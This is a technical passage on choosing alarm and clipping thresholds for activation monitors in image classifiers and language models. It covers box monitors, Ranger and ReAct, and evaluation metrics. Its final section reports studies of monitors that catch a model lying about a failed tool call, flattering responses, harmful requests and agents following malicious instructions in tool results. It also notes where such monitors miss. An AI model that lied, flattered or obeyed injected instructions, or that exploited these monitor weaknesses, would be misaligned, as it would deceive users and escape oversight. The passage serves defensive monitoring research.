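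Another remedy is to tolerate a few neurons outside their ranges. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a monitor by Hashemi and colleagues that gives each neuron a range of a few standard deviations around its mean and raises an alarm only if more than a chosen number of neurons are outside their ranges. If 512 neurons were independent and normally distributed, and each range extended three standard deviations either side of the mean, 75% of in-distribution inputs would have at least one neuron outside its range, but only 16% would have more than two.

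Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) later applied boxes to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in *LoRA-BAM*. They fine-tuned the model on medical exam questions and built boxes from the activations in the layers that fine-tuning had added. They then widened each box by a multiple of the standard deviation within its cluster. The monitor was meant to accept reworded medical questions and reject questions from other subjects. The table gives the share of questions it rejected.

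| Margin, in standard deviations | Reworded medical questions (false alarms) | Anatomy | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.4% | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 45.4% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 68% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 22% | 55% | 54% |

The narrowest margin rejected most of the questions the model was supposed to answer. Widening it to one standard deviation reduced false alarms to 9%, but the monitor then missed 78% of the questions on anatomy, the closest of the three subjects to medicine.

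In the same study, the researchers got a better result by fine-tuning the network with a penalty that kept the activations of a question and its rewording close together. They then set the margin so that the monitor accepted 95% of the normal data, which is a percentile rule. The monitor then rejected 3% of reworded medical questions, 55% of anatomy questions, 95% of law questions and 84% of computer science questions. No margin on the original model came close to this combination. With only 100 questions per subject, each detection rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points.

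### From one alarm per neuron to a count

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, build on the box monitor. They keep the minimum and maximum but no longer raise an alarm at the first violation. Instead, they count how many activations fall outside each box for the predicted class and use the lowest count as the score. Another version adds up the distances by which activations fall outside their limits. A third averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each.

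These boxes are built from so few images that the monitor has to count how many limits an image violates, rather than reject it for violating one. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, so a class with 500 images has 22 clusters of about 23 images each. A new value from the same distribution falls outside the range of 23 others with probability 2/24, or about 8%. With hundreds of monitored values, a new normal image would almost certainly violate at least one limit in every box. But if normal images typically violate 8% of the limits and OOD images violate 20%, the count can still separate them.

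Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the method on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Its "far" OOD images look very different from the normal ones, while its "near" OOD images show new but similar objects. The table compares the AUROC of the class-weighted count with that of the best competing method in each column.

| Normal images | Far OOD, range count | Far OOD, best competitor | Near OOD, range count | Near OOD, best competitor |
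|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 95.1% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 81.4% |

Ranges built from extremes can therefore compete with much more elaborate scores, particularly on far OOD images, but near OOD images are harder. Monitoring earlier layers too widened this gap on CIFAR-100. With the unweighted count, going from the last hidden layer alone to the largest set of layers raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 89.9% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 76.2%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near OOD images share edges and textures with in-distribution ones, so the early layers mostly add noise.

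More clusters helped on CIFAR-10, where each class has many images. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, more clusters slightly reduced near-OOD detection. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to noise in the extremes of small clusters.

Because the count is one number per image, setting the threshold at its 99th percentile on validation data gives about 1% false alarms, even if the individual ranges are unreliable. A contaminant that widens one box can still make the monitor miss OOD inputs that resemble it, but it doesn't change the other boxes.

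### Ranger: clipping at the maximum

Bounding activations can also limit the effect of hardware faults. Cosmic radiation and electrical disturbances occasionally flip a bit while a network is running, and one wrong value can spread through later layers and change the answer. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, present Ranger, which clips activations to the range they had on training data. This limits the size of the error without having to detect the fault, and the network can usually tolerate the remaining error.

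The position of the limits in the network also matters. In one example, a layer's values never exceed 10, but the next clipping step allows values up to 1,000. If a fault between the layer and the clipping step turns a 2 into 1,026, the clipping step reduces it only to 1,000. Ranger therefore also applies the limit of 10 to operations that cannot increase the values, such as taking the maximum of neighboring values.

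Chen and colleagues set the limits at the largest values in a random 20% of the training data. For VGG16, an image classifier, they used 186,056 images and one upper limit for each of 13 layers. Values on unseen data exceeded these limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases. This is close to the rate expected from the rank argument. If the network responded to new images exactly as it does to training images, at most 13 in 186,057 would exceed a limit, or about 3.5 in 50,000. One limit per layer keeps the number low because a layer with thousands of neurons adds only one chance of a violation.

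Clipping at the maximum didn't reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks Chen and colleagues tested. When they flipped random bits, clipping reduced the share of faults that led to a wrong classification from 14.92% to 0.44% on average across six image classifiers. The benefit was smaller for Dave, a network from Nvidia that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. They retrained Dave to give its answer in degrees instead of radians, which helped, and then tried lower clipping thresholds. The table shows the resulting steering errors without faults.

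| Clipping threshold | Average deviation per frame | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (100%) | 2.651° | 6.069° |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.883° | 8.572° |
| 99th percentile | 4.077° | 12.370° |
| 98th percentile | 4.884° | 13.940° |

Lowering the threshold from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile cut the share of faults that caused a steering error above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Clipping reduces a faulty value only to the threshold, so a lower threshold leaves a smaller error.

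Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy at the 99.9th percentile as marginal. The average deviation rose by 9%, which supports this, but the root mean square error rose by 41%. This measure squares each error before averaging, so it gives large errors more weight. Clipping must have made predictions much worse on some frames while leaving most almost unchanged. The affected frames may be those that need sharp steering, if the network represents a sharp turn with large activations. In a car, errors on such frames matter more than the average error.

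The lower threshold also reduces accuracy on every drive but helps only when a fault occurs. Chen and colleagues suggest it for systems especially prone to faults and keep the maximum as the default.

As with ReAct, these clipping percentiles don't show where to set alarm thresholds, because Chen and colleagues calculated them over individual activation values rather than whole images. If a layer produces 10,000 values per frame, an average of about ten exceed the 99.9th percentile, so a monitor that flagged each one would raise alarms constantly.

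### Using the range as a fault alarm

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the same ranges could detect faults as well as limit them. They took the limits from 143,000 ImageNet training images and confirmed that no fault-free test image produced a value beyond them. Then they flipped bits in the stored weights or the activations of three image classifiers and checked whether any value fell outside its range.

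The alarm caught at least 98.9% of the faults that made a correct classification wrong. For faults in the weights, nearly all alarms without a numerical breakdown were for such harmful faults. For faults in the activations, the proportion was 98% in ResNet-50, 91% in AlexNet and 82% in VGG-16. The remaining alarms were for real faults that did not change the classification, rather than for normal inputs.

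This success depends on the 32-bit format in which computers usually store numbers. Flipping the most significant bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2 to the power of 128, or about 3 × 10^38, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 3 × 10^36. The largest normal activation in ResNet-50 was below 45. For a fault like this, it makes no difference whether the alarm threshold is the maximum, 1.5 times the maximum or a million times it. More than 99% of the harmful weight faults came from this bit. Harmful faults in the activations of VGG-16 and AlexNet more often came from other bits, but the alarm still caught more than 99% of them.

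Geissler and colleagues also found that setting an out-of-range value to zero worked better than Ranger's method of lowering it to the limit, especially for weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet. With one or ten faults per image, zeroing reduced the share of misclassified images to about 1% or less. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, however, zeroing out-of-range values in VGG-16 on normal inputs with no faults made the network misclassify three of five inputs.

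The two results are compatible. An enormous value from a flipped bit contains almost no useful information, so it is best to remove it. A large value from a rare normal image is part of what the network uses to produce its answer, so reducing it slightly does much less harm than removing it. The best repair, like the choice of alarm threshold, therefore depends on whether extreme values come from contaminants or from rare normal inputs.

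### From bit flips to unfamiliar inputs

The fault experiments support the conclusion that a maximum is a stable threshold that normal inputs rarely exceed, given well over 100,000 clean images and one limit per layer. This also applies to OOD detection, but the high detection rates for faults do not, because an unfamiliar input passes through the same weights as a normal one and wouldn't be expected to produce a value of 10^36.

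An out-of-distribution input may not leave any neuron's range. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 10 on normal data and always have nearly equal values. An input that gives 9 on one and 1 on the other is unlike anything in the data, but both values are within their ranges. Cheng and colleagues use a similar example in their 2023 tutorial to show why checking each neuron separately is not enough. Lowering the maximum to the 99th percentile wouldn't help much, since neither value is extreme. Clustering can help, because separate boxes for low, medium and high values would exclude most of the space where the neurons disagree. A score that measures how the neurons vary together addresses the problem more directly.

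OOD inputs that leave the normal range may do so by only a small amount, so a wide margin that does no harm in fault detection can make an OOD detector miss most of them. In the medical question experiment, widening the boxes by another 0.8 standard deviations lowered the detection rate for anatomy questions from 84% to 22%. The same change would not affect the detection of a weight that has grown by a factor of 10^38.

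Contaminated data harm both kinds of monitor, but the contamination is easier to find when a hardware fault caused it. If a bit flips while the developer records the ranges, a layer's maximum could become 10^36, and clipping at that value would protect against almost nothing. Reloading the network and rerunning the input that gave the highest value would expose the error, because a temporary fault is unlikely to recur, while a rare normal input gives the same large activation again. An OOD image in the validation data also gives the same activation every time, so the developer has to look at the image itself.

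## Image benchmark experiments on clipping percentiles

Clipping large activations limits the damage from hardware faults and can also make OOD images easier to detect. ReAct is the best-known method that uses clipping for detection. Several studies have measured how detection changes as the clipping limit rises from the middle of the distribution of normal activations to the maximum. These studies vary the percentile used for clipping, not the one used for alarms, but they show how much the extreme activations in normal data matter to a detector.

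### How ReAct scores an image

ReAct's clipping threshold c is a percentile, usually the 90th, of the last hidden layer's activations on in-distribution images. Sun and colleagues pool these activations across all units (2,048 per image for ResNet-50), so the same c applies to every unit.

After ReAct clips a new image's activations at c, the network's final layer computes one number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of them. The energy score combines the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into a single number:

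$$E(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

If one logit is well above the rest, the energy is almost equal to that logit. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give an energy just over 10. Normal images tend to have high energy, so a higher score −E means a more abnormal input.

The alarm threshold is a cutoff on this score, usually set to accept 95% of normal images. Changing c changes every score, so the developer then has to recompute the alarm threshold.

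Clipping slightly lowers the network's accuracy, but Sun and colleagues point out that the network can avoid this loss by using the unclipped activations to classify an image once the detector has accepted it.

### The percentile sweep

Sun and colleagues tested seven clipping percentiles on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The results are averages over four OOD datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

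| Clipping percentile | Clipping threshold c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.1% | 92.1% | 72.9% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
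| 10th | 0.06 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 1.2% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gave about half of the best improvement in FPR95, without reducing accuracy. Thresholds at the 85th and 95th percentiles gave an FPR95 within four percentage points of the result at the 90th. Below the 80th, detection worsened rapidly, and at the 65th it was much worse than with no clipping. A developer who is unsure of the right percentile is therefore safer choosing a higher one.

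The benefit also depended on the OOD images. Clipping at the 90th percentile reduced FPR95 from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on Textures.

### Why moderate clipping separates the two groups

A few units spike on OOD images and raise the logits, so the images have high energy and look in-distribution. Clipping removes more from these spikes than from normal activations, so it lowers the energy of OOD images more than that of in-distribution images.

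Sun and colleagues make this precise with a simple model. Suppose a unit's activation z follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero. The average amount that clipping removes is

$$\mathbb{E}[z-\min(z,c)] = \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - (c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it that lies below a given value. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, clipping removes 0.04 on average from a unit with σ = 0.5, and 0.20 from one with σ = 1. Doubling the spread therefore makes the reduction almost five times as large. Skewness has a similar effect. If σ stays at 0.5 but the distribution has a longer upper tail (a skewness parameter of −0.4 in their model), the reduction rises from 0.04 to 0.14. Activations on OOD images were both more spread out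 and more skewed upward than on normal images.

The model explains why clipping helps, but it doesn't predict how low the threshold should be. Lowering c from 1 to 0.5 widens the gap between the average reductions for the two spreads in the example from 0.16 to 0.20. In the experiment, however, c = 0.5 was the 65th percentile, where detection collapsed. The average reduction doesn't account for the information lost to clipping. At the 65th percentile, clipping sets 35% of normal activations to the same value, so the network can no longer use the differences between them.

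Sun and colleagues trace the large activations partly to batch normalization, which rescales each unit by its mean and variance on the training data. Those statistics are wrong for OOD images. When the researchers recomputed them on a batch of iNaturalist images, the spikes disappeared and AUROC rose to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for the energy score alone. A deployed detector can't do this, because it would need to know which inputs were OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalization had similar spikes, so batch normalization can't be the only cause. ReAct cut average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with one kind and from 50.3% to 26.8% with the other.

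### From the maximum to the 90th percentile

ReAct's sweep does not include clipping at the maximum. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a limit at the maximum with a more general method. Their shaping function multiplies each activation by a factor that depends on the activation's size. They divide the range between a lower and an upper limit into 100 equal intervals and calculate one factor for each, proportional to how much the activations in that interval contribute, on average, to the largest logit of normal images. They set activations outside the limits to zero.

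The limits are percentiles of the activations on training images, normally the 0.1st and 99.9th. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by moving both limits together on ResNet-50 and averaging the results over eight OOD datasets.

| Lower and upper percentile | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 42.42% | 87.90% |
| 0.01st and 99.99th | 42.22% | 87.97% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th | 41.82% | 88.11% |
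| 0.5th and 99.5th | 41.01% | 88.44% |
| 1st and 99th | 41.00% | 88.50% |
| 5th and 95th | 47.85% | 86.41% |
| 10th and 90th | 57.45% | 83.60% |

The largest activation was 20.65, the 99.99th percentile was 5.64, the 99.9th was 3.88 and the 99th was 2.28. Lowering the upper limit from the maximum to the 99th percentile reduced it by a factor of nine but improved FPR95 by only 1.4 percentage points.

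One reason is that few activations lie in the upper part of the range. With the limit at the maximum, each interval is about 0.21 wide and 99% of activations fall into the lowest 12, so nearly all the data get only about a dozen different factors. However, Zhao and colleagues found that ten intervals or fewer give most of the method's benefit.

The shaping function lost most of its benefit at the 90th percentile, where its FPR95 was 57.45%, compared with 60.97% for the plain energy score. ReAct with the same percentile had an FPR95 of 42.29% on the same eight datasets. The main difference is that ReAct lowers the largest tenth of activations to the limit, while the shaping function sets them to zero. Large activations on in-distribution images carry useful information, so the limit has to be much higher when activations above it are removed than when they are only reduced.

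These limits clip individual activations. An image has about 20 activations above the 99th percentile on average, and clipping one changes only one term in the sum that gives each logit. The alarm depends on the final score, and its threshold accepts 95% of normal images wherever the limits are set. The near tie between the maximum and the 99th percentile is therefore not evidence that the two would work equally well as alarm thresholds.

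The two thresholds would behave very differently in a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any activation exceeded the threshold. An OOD image whose largest activation was 10 would trigger an alarm with a threshold of 5.64 but not with 20.65. The lower threshold could also flag as many as a fifth of normal images, because each image has 2,048 activations and any of them could exceed it.

The maximum, 20.65, is also more sensitive to contaminants than the 99.99th percentile, 5.64. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images produce about 2.6 billion activations in this layer. One corrupted image can set the maximum, but it supplies only 2,048 of those values. Moving the 99.99th percentile onto a contaminant's value would take at least 129 corrupted images, even if every unit were extremely active in each.

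### Fixed clipping rules on other networks

Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison on transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 in image recognition. They kept each method's published settings. The table shows AUROC for separating ImageNet, the normal data, from the same eight OOD datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer) |
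|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score without clipping | 81.0% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| ReAct, 90th percentile | 86.5% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| VRA-P, fixed limits of 0.5 and 1.0 | 88.6% | 35.7% | 17.6% |
| ASH-S, 90th percentile of each image | 90.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| Shaping function of Zhao and colleagues | 88.1% | 82.6% | 83.7% |

VRA-P sets activations below 0.5 to zero and clips those above 1.0. ASH-S removes the smallest 90% of each image's activations and enlarges the rest. Both did better than ReAct on ResNet-50 but far worse than chance on the transformers. This is probably because a transformer's last hidden activations can be negative, unlike ResNet-50's, so removing low values also removes negative ones that the network depends on.

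An AUROC of 17.6% means that the detector usually ranks OOD images as more normal than normal ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 82.4%, but a developer with only normal images wouldn't know to reverse it. The alarm threshold would still accept 95% of normal images, as intended, but the detector would miss more than 99% of the OOD images.

ReAct didn't fail this badly, but its advantage was less reliable. On ViT-B-16, its FPR95 was 73.8%, almost the same as the energy score's 74.0% without clipping, although its AUROC was higher. On Swin-B, it lowered FPR95 from 79.5% to 70.2%.

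A percentile adjusts to the scale of a network's activations, unlike a fixed limit. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, VRA-P used the 60th and 95th percentiles instead of fixed limits. Its AUROC on ViT-B-16 was 96.9%, close to the energy score's 97.2%. The dataset changed along with the limits, so the percentiles may not fully explain this result.

A percentile that works on one network can fail on another. With CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-101, ReAct at the 90th percentile raised FPR95 from 31.7% to 82.0%. In *Catalyst*, however, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found that ReAct lowered FPR95 from 22.4% to 17.1% with the same dataset and architecture. They used ReAct's selection procedure to choose the percentile separately for each network instead of using the 90th percentile for all of them. They also used different OOD datasets, so choosing the percentile separately may explain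 only part of the difference.

Regmi (2026) argues in *AdaSCALE* that no single percentile suits every image. The method builds on SCALE, which enlarges an image's activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from those above a fixed percentile. AdaSCALE varies this percentile from image to image. It slightly changes a few pixels and measures how much the largest activations shift, because they shift more on OOD images. It then compares this shift with the shifts for in-distribution validation images, and ten of these images can be enough. Images that look abnormal get less enlargement and therefore lower energy.

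Across eight architectures, Regmi's method had an average FPR95 about 15% lower than Zhao and colleagues' method for OOD images similar to the normal ones, and more than 21% lower for very different ones. Regmi's method is slower because it needs an extra pass through the network.

### Choosing the percentile with stand-ins for OOD data

A developer who has chosen a percentile, such as the 90th, can calculate the activation threshold c from in-distribution images alone. But testing whether the 90th percentile detects more OOD images than the 99th requires OOD images or a substitute for them, so researchers tune the percentile on stand-ins for OOD data.

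Sun and colleagues tested the seven percentiles from the sweep on images of random noise and chose the 90th, which had the lowest FPR95. It was also the best percentile on the real OOD images. They checked that noise produced the same kind of skewed activations as real OOD images, so the agreement was not pure chance.

*Catalyst* calculates the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel before the network averages the channel into a single activation. It clips these values at a percentile, adds them up and multiplies the energy score by the total. Hassan and colleagues choose the percentile by adding noise to in-distribution validation images, as a stand-in for OOD data, and testing how well the detector separates the noisy images from the originals. They say their evaluation assumes no OOD validation set. The method needs no real OOD images, but using noisy copies still involves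 a guess about what OOD inputs look like.

With ResNet-50 and ImageNet, *Catalyst* combined with ReAct had an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 30.8% for ReAct alone. The gains were marginal for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which Hassan and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two datasets' activations. Noise may also be a poor guide for this task because it degrades familiar objects and doesn't introduce new ones. Their experiments used only convolutional networks, so the failures on transformers may also occur with this method.

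Mondal and colleagues use real objects from held-out training classes as stand-ins, and retrain the network without those classes. For CIFAR-10, they hold out one to five of the ten classes and make ten random selections for each number, giving 50 networks. They train 80 networks for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each ImageNet architecture.

A search algorithm then looks for the detector setting with the best average AUROC across the networks trained with a given number of missing classes. Mondal and colleagues evaluate the settings again on fresh samples to decide how many classes to leave out. They use the chosen setting in the detector for the original network, which was trained on all classes. For ReAct, this setting is the clipping threshold itself, so the method assumes that activations have a similar scale in the original and retrained networks. Transferring the percentile instead would avoid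 that assumption.

The experiments compared held-out classes with two other stand-ins for OOD data: random noise, and normal images with small changes designed to mislead the network. The table shows ReAct's AUROC with each stand-in, averaged over each network's five or six OOD test sets.

| Normal data and network | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
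| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 79.8% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

No stand-in was best in every experiment. Noise worked well for the ImageNet network on which Sun and colleagues had used it, but on CIFAR-100 it did almost four percentage points worse than held-out classes. Held-out classes were always close to the best option, which matters to a developer who can't tell which option is best.

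Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with the standard procedure of the OpenOOD benchmark, which tunes detectors on real OOD images. For ReAct, the results differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on every dataset. Tuning on held-out classes did slightly better on CIFAR-10, and the benchmark's procedure did better on ImageNet when the OOD images were very different from the normal ones. The benchmark takes its tuning images from collections that also appear among its test sets, which gave its procedure an advantage that a deployed detector wouldn't have.

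ReAct has only one setting, which limits how much its performance suffers when it is tuned on a poor substitute for out-of-distribution data. VRA, which is related to VRA-P, has three settings and was far more sensitive to the choice of tuning data. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 74.5% when tuned on noise and 89.8% when tuned on held-out classes.

Each experiment took Mondal and colleagues about half an hour on a workstation, but they warn that retraining could require much more computation for image segmentation and large language models. For ReAct, the gain over alternatives that need less computation was often too small to justify retraining. The number of held-out classes made little difference. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ReAct's average AUROC stayed between 86.1% and 86.7% whether 50 or 300 classes were held out, so a developer could save time by trying fewer values.

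### Stand-ins for setting the alarm threshold

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor set the detection threshold directly, using misclassified in-distribution images in place of OOD images. Their network has an extra output that estimates its confidence, and the detector flags images with low confidence. They chose the threshold that best separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones, then applied it to OOD images.

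The error measure is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the error for three networks was 10.9%, 9.7% and 9.1% when the threshold was set using real OOD images, and 12.7%, 10.6% and 10.8% when it was set using misclassified images instead. This increase is small for a method that needs no outside data. However, the method needs misclassified images, and these networks misclassified only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 test images, so 1,000 validation images would contain about 30 to 60 examples.

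Real OOD images can be worse than these mistakes for setting a threshold if they resemble the normal data too closely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to set thresholds for two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the point where false alarms and misses were equally common. ODIN then flagged 19.6% of normal images and SNGP flagged 16.2%. ODIN missed 17.0% of house numbers at this threshold, compared with 50.9% at a threshold with 5% false alarms. The stand-in data thus determines the balance between false alarms and misses, so the developer cannot choose the false alarm rate directly.

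### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

The clipping studies measure success by AUROC and FPR95, but neither metric shows how a detector performs when its alarm threshold is set from the maximum or a scaled percentile. Suppose normal scores follow the exponential distribution from the earlier examples and OOD scores are spread evenly between 4 and 6. AUROC is then 99.2%. The threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs is 3.0, and at that threshold the detector catches every OOD input, so FPR95 is zero.

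| Alarm threshold | Value | Share of OOD inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 3.0 | 0% |
| 99th percentile | 4.6 | 30% |
| 1.5 × 99th percentile | 6.9 | 100% |
| Average maximum of 1,000 scores | 7.5 | 100% |

A developer who can tolerate 5% false alarms can trust the excellent benchmark results, but a detector limited to 0.1% false alarms would detect no out-of-distribution inputs.

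FPR95 is even less informative under the reverse definition, which takes the threshold from OOD scores. A developer with only normal data couldn't find this threshold, and it changes with the kind of anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, uses this definition. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection for graphs, also uses it and calls the measure independent of the threshold, which is true only in the sense that nobody has to choose the threshold by hand.

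Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that takes the distance between scores into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate at every possible threshold t and average the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\int_0^1 P(s_{\text{normal}}>t)\,dt + \int_0^1 P(s_{\text{OOD}}\le t)\,dt\right]$$

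A lower AUTC is better. If every normal input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, AUTC is 0, and any threshold in between separates the two groups. If the two groups have the same score distribution, AUTC is 0.5.

The first integral equals the average normal score, and the second equals one minus the average OOD score. AUTC therefore simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \text{mean normal score} - \text{mean OOD score}}{2}$$

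Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% but very different AUTC values, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives normal inputs scores near 0.1 and OOD inputs scores near 0.9, its AUTC is about 0.1. If the scores are instead near 0.49 and 0.51, its AUTC is about 0.49, and a small error in the threshold could make it misclassify many inputs.

But the simplified formula also shows that AUTC depends only on two averages, while an alarm threshold at a high percentile depends on the tail. In the tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, SNGP had the better AUTC on TinyImageNet, at 26.4% against 33.6% for ODIN. At the same 5% false alarm rate, however, SNGP missed more than three times as many TinyImageNet images as ODIN.

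AUTC also requires scores between 0 and 1, so it depends on how they are scaled. Suppose normal scores average 1, OOD scores average 6, and a developer divides all scores by the largest one. If the largest is 10, AUTC is 0.25. If a contaminant raises it to 30, AUTC becomes 0.42, although the detector ranks all the other inputs as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes AUTC, and that AUTC gives false alarms and misses equal weight, though one may matter more than the other in practice.

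*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, discusses AUTC alongside the older measures and describes the 95% level in FPR95 as arbitrary. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting AUTC together with both error rates at one threshold, chosen from normal data or from a separate OOD validation set and kept the same for every test set. For ReAct, this would mean calculating the clipping and alarm thresholds on validation images, fixing both, and then counting false alarms on new normal images and misses on each OOD dataset.

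## Thresholds on language-model activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every hidden unit produces a new activation at each token. A monitor therefore gets 300 values from a 300-token response for each unit or direction it watches. If it flags any value above the 99th percentile of normal tokens, false alarms add up across tokens as they do across neurons. If tokens were independent, 95% of normal responses would contain at least one false alarm.

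### From many tokens to one score

As with many neurons, the solution is to combine the token values into one score per response and set the threshold on the scores of validation responses. The score can be the maximum over tokens even if the threshold is not set by the maximum rule. For example, a developer can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these per-response maximums.

The best way to combine token values into one score depends on how many tokens in an abnormal response have abnormal values. Suppose normal token values are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every response has 300 tokens. To flag 1% of normal responses, the threshold must be 3.99 for the maximum over tokens, 0.13 for the mean and 1.92 for the 95th percentile. The table shows the detection rates at these thresholds.

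| Change in an OOD response | Maximum over tokens | Mean over tokens | 95th percentile over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens rise by 6 | 100% | 10% | 7% |
| 30 tokens rise by 2 | 51% | 87% | 98% |
| All 300 tokens rise by 0.3 | 3% | 99.8% | 52% |

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found that the mean has the same weakness in a related score. They averaged perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is under a language model, over whole conversations. This worked well for flattering responses, in which many tokens are unusual. It worked poorly when a model lied about a failed software call, because only a few tokens revealed the lie and averaging diluted their effect on the score.

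The false-positive rate also depends on response length. In the example, a normal response of 3,000 tokens has ten times as many chances of a high value, so the maximum over tokens flags 9.6% of such responses instead of 1%. The mean varies more in short responses, so the same threshold flags 23% of normal responses with 30 tokens. Validation responses should therefore have the same mix of lengths as responses in deployment, or each range of lengths needs its own threshold.

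A monitor can also read a single token instead of combining several. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors for harmful requests in 15 models at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the model's reply. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model refused. Just before the reply, the monitor caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. But the monitor's score there largely followed the model's decision to refuse, so it is a weak safeguard for requests the model would answer. At the end of the instruction, the score depended less on that decision but was less reliable on reworded requests.

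One score per response may not be enough for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests monitors on an agent that reads tool results containing malicious instructions. The agent attempts each task ten times, and the threshold is set from the highest score among each task's safe attempts. A monitor that averaged activations over tokens had an AUROC of 92% on single attempts, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms per task, it detected none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. A monitor that used only the last token detected two.

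### Massive activations

In most language models, a few tokens produce enormous values, called massive activations, in a few hidden units, even on ordinary text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these values to one layer, whose feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) amplifies the affected tokens to hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens.

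The first token is the most consistent location. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes this to the token's position rather than its meaning. In attention, the step in which a token takes in information from earlier ones, the first token can attend only to itself. Attention then reduces to a fixed transformation, the same for every prompt, that pushes the token toward the direction that triggers the amplification. Periods and line breaks can behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves.

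Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single channel in the input to the amplifying block controls whether a token develops massive activations. The channel's position is fixed for each model. When its value is large enough, or small enough in some models, the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of massive activations.

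Massive activations make a maximum threshold on token values too high, even when the validation data contains no contaminants. Suppose a unit's ordinary values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the first token of every text has the value 1,000. The maximum rule sets the threshold at 1,000, so it misses a later token with an abnormal value of 50. Inspecting the validation data for contaminants won't help, because every normal text contains a value of 1,000.

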